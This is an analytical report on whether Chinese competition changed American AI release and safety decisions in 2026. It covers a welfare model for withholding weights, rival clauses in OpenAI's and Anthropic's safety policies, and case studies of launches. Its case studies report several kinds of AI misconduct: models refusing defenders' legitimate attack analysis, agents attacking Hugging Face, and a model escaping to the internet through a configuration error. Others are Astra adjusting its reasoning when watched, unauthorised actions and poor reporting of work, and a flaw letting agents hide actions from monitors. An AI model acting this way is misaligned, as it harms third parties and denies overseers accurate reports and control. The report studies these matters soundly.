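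On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day, at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price. The article suggested that this might lead customers to look for alternatives to American AI. By Parekh's estimate, however, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI by November, so any loss of customers did not do lasting damage. A delayed launch should also upset customers less than losing a model they already use.

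If only one American company delayed, its customers could turn to another American company before a Chinese one. In Taboga's comparison, running the Artificial Analysis index in July cost $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5 and $2,437 with Kimi K3. K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared, at 33 tokens a second. Grok scored lower, but customers who wanted to save money did not need a Chinese model.

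Running a Chinese model privately sacrifices more quality than the rankings suggest. According to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says companies decide whether to pay for closed models one workload at a time. If so, cheap Chinese models will take much of the simple work whether or not American companies delay.

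A delay could lose customers for difficult work, where China seems to be further behind. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. A six-month release delay would leave US developers some lead on the private tests even if Chinese progress did not slow. It could erase their whole lead on the public tests, which are the only ones some buyers will check.

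### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI did most of the research. In Gan's full-speed scenario, developers need about 15 months to get halfway to the final stage and three months for the rest. A rival that followed the same path three months behind would be halfway there when the leader finished. By the same formula, a rival six months behind would be 29% of the way there, and one nine months behind would be 18%.

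The risk to the US lead is a serious objection to slowing development, because a six-month delay could turn a huge advantage in capability into a modest one. It is a much weaker objection to releasing models later, since developers can still use a withheld model to speed up their own research. Researchers at Chinese companies told Hindustan Times that AI able to build its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

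The danger grows in the same months. Gan puts three-quarters of the total hazard in the second half of the path, which takes three months at full speed. A developer with a nine-month lead could stretch those three months to nine and still finish three months before a rival that didn't slow down. If the lead allows only a limited slowdown, it is probably better to slow down then than by the same amount years earlier. But a company would have to recognise that it had reached that stage.

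### Whom a withheld open-weight model delays

A release policy also affects who can attack and who can defend. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this choice for a developer that has finished a model useful for both purposes. It can choose among four policies:

- controlled access, in which users reach the model only through a service
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the developer publishes the weights
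- open weights with safeguards
- open weights with minimal restrictions

A closed model on general sale counts as controlled access here, so "withholding" in this model means keeping the weights private.

The model includes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include software maintainers, companies and public bodies. Commey measures welfare as

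*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit from using the model, *H* is the expected harm, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. *I* is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as those from publishing weights that cannot be recalled.

In Commey's baseline, if the developer keeps the weights private, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year (*λ_S*) and defenders at a rate of 0.70 (*λ_D*). The average wait is 1/*λ*, or about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

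Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they would gain its capability without the release at a faster rate than defenders would (*λ_S* > *λ_D*). Releasing the model after one year would help each group in proportion to the chance that it still lacked the capability, e^(−*λ*). At the baseline rates, that chance is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, withholding it has deprived defenders of more.

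That doesn't prove the developer should publish. An opportunistic attacker with no other way to get such a model gains the full 100%. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With *λ_S* at 0.2 and *λ_D* at 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability as to the defenders'.

In a simplified version, there can be a threshold for *λ_S* above which publishing is better than controlled access:

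*λ_S*\* = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*)

*θ* is how much worse publishing would be than controlled access if adversaries had no other source, divided by all the harm they could do with the model. If *ρ* is 0.35, Commey's value, and *θ* is 0.5, publishing is better when adversaries would take less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If *θ* is 0.75, that limit falls to about 11 months. Severe misuse or irreversible losses can raise *θ* to 1 or more, in which case controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

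A defender-first window helps only if defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders install it at a rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ_S*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ_S*)*τ*))

At the baseline rates, with the defenders' rate *μ* at 2.5, a six-month window succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year window 70%. If defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (*λ_S* = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. A six-month delay can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how quickly people install patches.

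Commey compared all four policies at the baseline and then at 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The best window at the baseline lasted 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it isn't a recommendation.

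The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how withholding model weights can hinder defenders. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. Commey cautions that one incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen. A special access programme for identified emergency teams might have solved the problem without published weights.

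Chinese open-weight models make substitutes easier for everyone to find, so an American company achieves less by keeping its own weights private. If a Chinese state agency already has an equally good model, withholding an American one does nothing to stop it. Commey finds that publishing with safeguards is then better if the yearly gains for users and defenders, minus the harm from extra misuse, exceed *ρ* times the one-time irreversible harm.

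The model starts after a developer has finished its AI, so it leaves out any help that published weights would give Chinese developers in building their next one. In its baseline, everyone can also use published weights immediately, although a state agency can obtain the 64 or more accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 much more easily than a small hospital can. When Commey added delays in putting the weights to use, immediate publication with safeguards was better than a defender-first window only if defenders could use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

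## What developers' safety policies say about rivals

Developers' safety policies also include Commey's point that withholding a model achieves little once adversaries have an equally good one. In such a policy, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous and promises safeguards for models that have them. An adjustment clause lets the developer relax a safeguard or a pause because of what rivals do.

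OpenAI and Anthropic both make allowances for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI promises safeguards but may lower them after a rival has been less careful. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only under certain conditions, including that Anthropic has a significant lead.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Both policies draw on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. The absolute risk of a model is the harm it could do if no similar model existed. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what people can already do with other models:

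marginal risk = harm with both models available − harm with only the rival's model available

Suppose attackers use a rival's freely available model for 1,000 attacks a year, and 100 succeed. If an American company then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, some attackers may switch to it, but about 100 attacks will still succeed. The marginal risk of the American release is close to zero, although either model alone would have made 100 successful attacks possible.

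The result changes if the American model is better. If 200 of the 1,000 attacks would succeed with it, releasing it adds 100 successful attacks. An equally capable model can also add risk if it is easier to use. Kimi K3 needs a rack of servers, so an attacker who can't afford one would gain from a similar model sold by subscription.

In July's hacking tests, K3 was so far behind the leading American models that an attacker who needed their abilities could not have used K3 instead. K3's existence was therefore a poor reason to release an American model without safeguards.

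### OpenAI: lower safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, and it will halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

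The adjustment clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
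- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only rivals that release a model. The full clause also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it, but OpenAI would struggle to confirm what a Chinese company's unreleased model can do.

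The clause makes no exception for Chinese or open-weight models, so such a model would count if it reached a threshold. K3 probably didn't reach High in cybersecurity. One way to reach it is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems. MiniMax's M4 is a stronger candidate, because the company says the model found unknown vulnerabilities and chained them together. But OpenAI would need better confirmation than MiniMax's own account.

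OpenAI can also easily remain "more protective" than an open-weight rival, because almost any working restriction on a closed model is stricter than refusals that users can train away. The condition about overall risk would then be the only serious limit on how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The evidence it considers includes the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other companies have already deployed. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement. A rival's release could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without announcing an adjustment, although it promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

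The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The adjustment clause is weak in the same way, because OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on legal compliance and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter tests of alignment during training, but no change to the clause on rivals. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first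 Critical model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI is not publicly known to have revised the clause.

### Anthropic: from a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures.

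In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) replaced the general promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

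The current version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains three commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
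- If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay its own models until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

This policy defines a highly capable model as one that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose help with research doubles the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that overall progress must speed up, so AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Under this definition, a model could be extremely good at hacking without triggering the commitments to delay.

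One careless competitor can also stop both of Anthropic's commitments to delay from applying. If a Chinese developer were close to building a highly capable model and could not show that it was safe, Anthropic would no longer be alone in the lead, and its competitors would no longer all have strong safety measures. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but neither commitment would require it to.

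Anthropic (2026) stated this freedom to pause more clearly in April's version 3.1. In the July text, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. This is much weaker than a promise, although Anthropic can still be more cautious than its policy requires.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What loosens the commitment? | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | A rival has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe |
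| Who decides? | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice and under a board committee's oversight | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Would a Chinese open-weight model count? | Yes, if it reaches the threshold | Yes, if it is highly capable or soon will be |
| What must the company disclose? | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stricter than the rival's | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to obtain regulation |
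| What minimum remains? | Safeguards stricter than the rival's | At least its present protections against chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic must make these disclosures if it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. They appear in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and may redact. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see it and comment publicly.

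OpenAI's minimum safety standard depends on a rival's, so it can fall far if the rival is careless. Anthropic's minimum is fixed, but it is most definite for chemical and biological weapons. For AI that automates research, Anthropic lists security and monitoring measures it will take, but says it cannot by itself guarantee how safe such AI will be.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The passage included no specific trigger, disclosure rule or minimum, and made no exception for Chinese or open-weight developers. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version in September 2025, which Google DeepMind updated in April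 2026, so the February wording may no longer describe its policy.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, included marginal risk in its definition of danger. Meta would stop developing a model at the critical level, which a model reached if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a Chinese open-weight model already made an attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. Meta would then not need a separate clause about rivals, or need to announce that it was lowering its safeguards.

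xAI's August 2025 framework set limits on its own models' behaviour. For example, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This limit doesn't depend on what rivals do. It is narrower than a commitment to pause, however, because a model can pass by refusing the questions while still having the dangerous knowledge.

### A Chinese model six months behind

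Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in January that reaches a new level of hacking ability, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one in July. Unless another company gets there sooner, OpenAI has no rival to cite from January to June. In July, it could reconsider the safeguards on its January model. By then it would probably have a better model, and the Chinese one would not be a reason to reconsider the safeguards on that.

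OpenAI's clause therefore does little to justify releasing a new model sooner because of Chinese competition, but it can justify loosening restrictions on an older one. Loosening them might be reasonable if defenders need the model and attackers already have an equivalent. But a model that matches GPT-6 Astra on average could still be worse at hacking, so the comparison has to be based on the dangerous capability rather than a general ranking or a lag in months.

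Anthropic's policy depends more on forecasts, because it counts competitors that will "soon" have a highly capable model. Anthropic doesn't say how many months "soon" means or how long a lead must be to be significant. People could therefore disagree about whether a rival six months behind is close enough to end the commitment or far enough behind for a delay to be useful.

Pausing development would also shrink the lead that the commitment depends on. If Anthropic were nine months ahead of every competitor and considered a lead of less than three months insignificant, it could pause for about six months before the commitment ended, assuming competitors kept up their pace. In practice, an American competitor would probably close the gap before a Chinese one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models within ten days in November, so Anthropic is unlikely to lead all its American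 rivals by as much as the United States leads China.

### When each company cites the others

The most serious objection to marginal reasoning is that every company can use it. Imagine two companies with equally dangerous models. If one releases its model without safeguards, 100 attacks succeed. If both do, 105 succeed, so the second company can truthfully say it added only five. But if each expects the other to release first, each can use this argument to justify its own release, and 105 attacks succeed when there could have been none.

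OpenAI's conditions require it to confirm that a rival has acted, so an expectation isn't enough. They also prevent two companies with the same rule from using each other as an excuse at the same time, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. But both could cite a third developer that has almost no safeguards, and standards could then fall to just above those of the least careful company. Anthropic's policy is more exposed to circular reasoning, because two companies with that policy could each consider the other a close and careless rival, and neither would then have a duty to delay.

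Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small, which at least stops it from presenting a low marginal risk as proof that its models are safe.

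A separate complaint is that Anthropic changed its promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the rewrite says that earlier versions always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and calls the change "massive". The commenter has the better argument about what readers could expect, because the old policy required Anthropic to make an exception if it wanted to continue without adequate safeguards, while the new one commits it to delay only in particular circumstances.

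A common rule would avoid much of this dispute, but antitrust law could deter companies from agreeing on one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes legal protection for cooperation on safety. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, which makes a very different promise about rivals. Under the charter, if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and help it. The charter leaves OpenAI to judge which projects qualify.

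OpenAI has also asked for common standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI says this would avoid putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this is hard to compare between companies.

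Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have invoked these provisions to release a model or continue training. When OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it announced a pause in some of its training rather than an adjustment because of a rival (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic weakened its promise in February because it feared that one developer might pause while others carried on without strong safeguards. In July, it wrote that this had not yet happened.

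## What developers did when they released or withheld models

American developers held back several of their most capable models in 2026 while Chinese competitors were some months behind, mostly citing the risks of hacking and loss of control. There is little evidence that Chinese competition led any of them to release a leading model sooner. The strongest evidence is a promise that OpenAI's Sam Altman made in January 2025, but the launch three days later was already scheduled.

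### What would show that China moved a decision

Chinese competition moved a decision only if the company would otherwise have released something different, or released it on another date or on other terms. Outsiders can't observe that alternative, so they have to look for indirect evidence:

- **A reason stated at the time.** An executive who names a Chinese model when announcing a decision is better evidence than a journalist who connects the two.
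- **A change from an earlier plan.** If a company had announced a date before the Chinese release and then brought it forward, something happened in between.
- **Internal documents.** Launch plans and messages between executives would be the best evidence, but none are publicly known for the decisions below.
- **No better explanation.** An American rival's launch, falling costs or customers' demands could have led to the same decision.

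The companies' own explanations are not fully reliable. A company that delays a model looks responsible if it cites safety, and a company asking Congress for tighter chip controls benefits from talking about China. A company's silence about its reasons also proves little, because nobody requires companies to explain why they launched a model when they did.

Timing by itself is also weak evidence that an American launch was a response to a Chinese one, because American companies launch models so often. OpenAI alone launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between the start of September and 26 October 2026. If American developers together launched just two major models a month, at random times, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one launch in the two weeks after any Chinese release.

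### DeepSeek R1 and the promise of earlier releases

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American technology shares fell a week later. In an X post dated 28 January, OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would deliver much better models. He added "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces the post. The post links earlier releases to a Chinese model more clearly than any later statement, because it mentions both within a few lines.

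Altman didn't say which releases he meant. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but it had indicated roughly that timing before R1 came out, so the launch isn't clear evidence that he kept the promise. In December, OpenAI had said o3-mini could be out by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman said the launch was "a couple of weeks" away, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*.

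R1 could still have influenced the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini. On 23 January, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would also get the model, and on 26 January he promised Plus subscribers 100 queries a day, as BGR reported. DeepSeek offered R1 for free, which gave OpenAI a reason to be generous. Both offers came after R1's release but before the stock market fell, and they don't show whether OpenAI had planned them before R1 came out.

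In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1's release, Amodei said that people were "way overreacting" to DeepSeek's low costs, which he thought were in line with costs falling roughly fourfold each year across the industry. But he considered it a milestone that a Chinese company could build a model close to the frontier. In response, he asked for stricter export controls, including a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with the existing rules.

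Amodei also told ChinaTalk that open weights were mostly a "red herring". He estimated that a rival model's strength accounted for 80–90% of its commercial importance. A company that believes this has little reason to publish its own weights just because a Chinese competitor has, and Anthropic has kept its leading models closed.

He called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He already had the idea of using part of the lead for safety, such as six months of a two-year lead. The same share, a quarter, of today's measured lead of six to seven months would be about seven weeks. R1 clearly influenced what Anthropic wanted from Washington, but the interview gives no sign that it changed the date of an Anthropic release.

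### OpenAI's open-weight model

Shortly after OpenAI launched o3-mini, Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit. According to the technology journalist Javier Pastor, Altman admitted that DeepSeek's success had cost OpenAI some of its lead and said the company might have been on the wrong side of history about open source. The news agency AFP linked this change of mind to the "DeepSeek shock" in the headline of its Fortune article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In early August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years.

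China probably influenced OpenAI's 2025 decision to publish model weights. Meta had been releasing Llama's weights since 2023 without OpenAI following, so competition from American open models doesn't explain the change. Altman's remarks about releasing weights came within two weeks of R1's release.

OpenAI may have had reasons besides Chinese competition to release an open model. *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes how OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses about ten open models to avoid being tied to one supplier. Customers like OCBC would have given OpenAI a reason to release one anyway. But OCBC's models included China's Qwen and DeepSeek, so customer demand and Chinese competition were partly the same pressure. The White House also called for leading American open models in July 2025, but OpenAI was already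 preparing one.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice despite Chinese competition. In June, it delayed the release by a month. On 11 July, less than a week before the new date, Altman postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that weights can't be recalled once they are out, according to a TechCrunch report carried by the Greek site Liberal.gr. That same day, Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI still waited about three more weeks to release its own model.

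Altman's reason for the delay was a good one for any company about to publish weights. It's possible that OpenAI was instead worried about launching next to K2 because K2 might be the stronger open model, but that can't explain the earlier delay in June. Aidan Clark, who led the team, said it wanted a model it could be proud of "on all axes", which would fit either explanation.

OpenAI also kept its best model, GPT-5, closed when it released it that summer. Artificial Analysis rated a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 above gpt-oss, though that version was almost twice as large. With gpt-oss, OpenAI was competing for people who wanted to run a model themselves, and in 2025 many of the best models available to them were Chinese.

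### The weeks after Kimi K3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Axios reported on the day Moonshot announced K3 that both companies were already building these models, so neither launch shows that K3 changed their plans. Anthropic might have launched a few days earlier because of K3, but nobody outside the company can tell, because Anthropic had not announced a date in advance as OpenAI had for o3-mini.

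On 7 August, three weeks after K3's release, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Any pressure K3 put on OpenAI to release its next flagship quickly was not enough to prevent the delay.

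### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself, and Anthropic briefed senior members of the Trump administration about it, according to Claw Times.

Chinese competition gave Anthropic little reason to sell Mythos more widely right away. A few weeks after Mythos's limited release, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. OpenAI, the closer rival, also restricted access. About a month after Mythos, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of partners and still blocked them from using it to write malware or attack other people's systems.

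According to TecAdmin, Mythos 5.2, released in November, is still restricted and costs the same as Fable 5.2. The restriction was therefore more than a pause before general sale. Because the prices match, Anthropic doesn't earn more per token by restricting access, and it gives up sales to everyone it turns away.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed Astra's training as well as its release. In August, it said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. This was a brief case of pacing, as this report defines it. OpenAI cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, early signs of Astra's hacking ability, and the speed of its own research.

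Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. These burdens make the safety explanation more convincing than a press release would, because OpenAI had no obvious commercial gain from the delay.

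On 10 August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) presents the release as a way to help defenders prepare for autonomous cyberattacks, and notes that leading models had been refusing many of their requests. OpenAI may have been influenced by Hugging Face's staff, who had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused to help. But OpenAI had a more direct reason to help defenders, since its own agents had carried out that attack.

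By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model anyway that week, but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

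Less than a month had passed since the first warning. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did something misaligned in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model sometimes recognised that it was being watched and adjusted its explanations. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes both results. OpenAI might have waited longer if it had no competitors, but its public reasons don't show which competitor influenced its timing.

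### Meta's Muse

Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and a company delaying a model on its own helped his case. The delay still shows that Meta was willing to release a model later than it could have, even though it had fallen behind its American rivals.

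### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside, GPT-6.1 Sol goes on sale

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and unauthorised actions, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes this explanation, which does not mention China or any other competitor.

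OpenAI changed its earlier plan and decided not to sell this model despite the strength of Chinese models, which is the opposite of what the race argument predicts. It may have been protecting its reputation as much as the public, because customers don't want an assistant that does things they haven't authorised.

OpenAI held back its flagship, Astra, but on 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent at a fifth of the price. The problems it described were with Astra, and it had launched GPT-6 Sol just a week earlier, so it was updating the cheaper model quickly regardless of what happened to the flagship. Releasing Sol while withholding Astra therefore doesn't show that OpenAI felt more pressure to release cheap models, where Chinese companies compete hardest.

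### October to December 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for roughly a week in late September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training under stricter conditions than before. It now trains its frontier models without any internet access and says it will keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards. During the pause, it used AI agents to attack its training environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave limited access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. METR and Redwood Research, two AI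 safety research organisations, separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have gone on sale. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests.

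Competition between American companies explains OpenAI's launch of Astra better than competition from China does. OpenAI said Astra did better than Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days earlier and was about to go public. Bloomberg describes the two companies as fighting over business customers and doesn't mention a Chinese developer.

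Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than the ones they have released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard or impossible to control in tests. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. They feared that executives would put profits before safety.

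Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If the employees are right, the companies are already withholding some of their most capable models for more than a few weeks of tests.

Chinese developers became more careful during the same months. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as MiniMax did with M4. Z.ai ran security reviews and published the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of extreme risks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes it as the first such report from a major Chinese AI company. Thorbecke also cites an analysis in which only 3.6% of 857 model releases since 2021, or about 31, came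 with a safety report from the developer.

Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad about AI risk and to growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. The same test is inconclusive for these decisions too. But several of these companies accepted a weaker product or a slower release even though all of them were behind the American frontier.

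### Prices and lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic have set the prices of their best models in step. The November prices below come from TecAdmin and InfoCity. The earlier Astra price is calculated from OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 and $10, cost a fifth as much as Astra.

| Model | Earlier price per million tokens (input / output) | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
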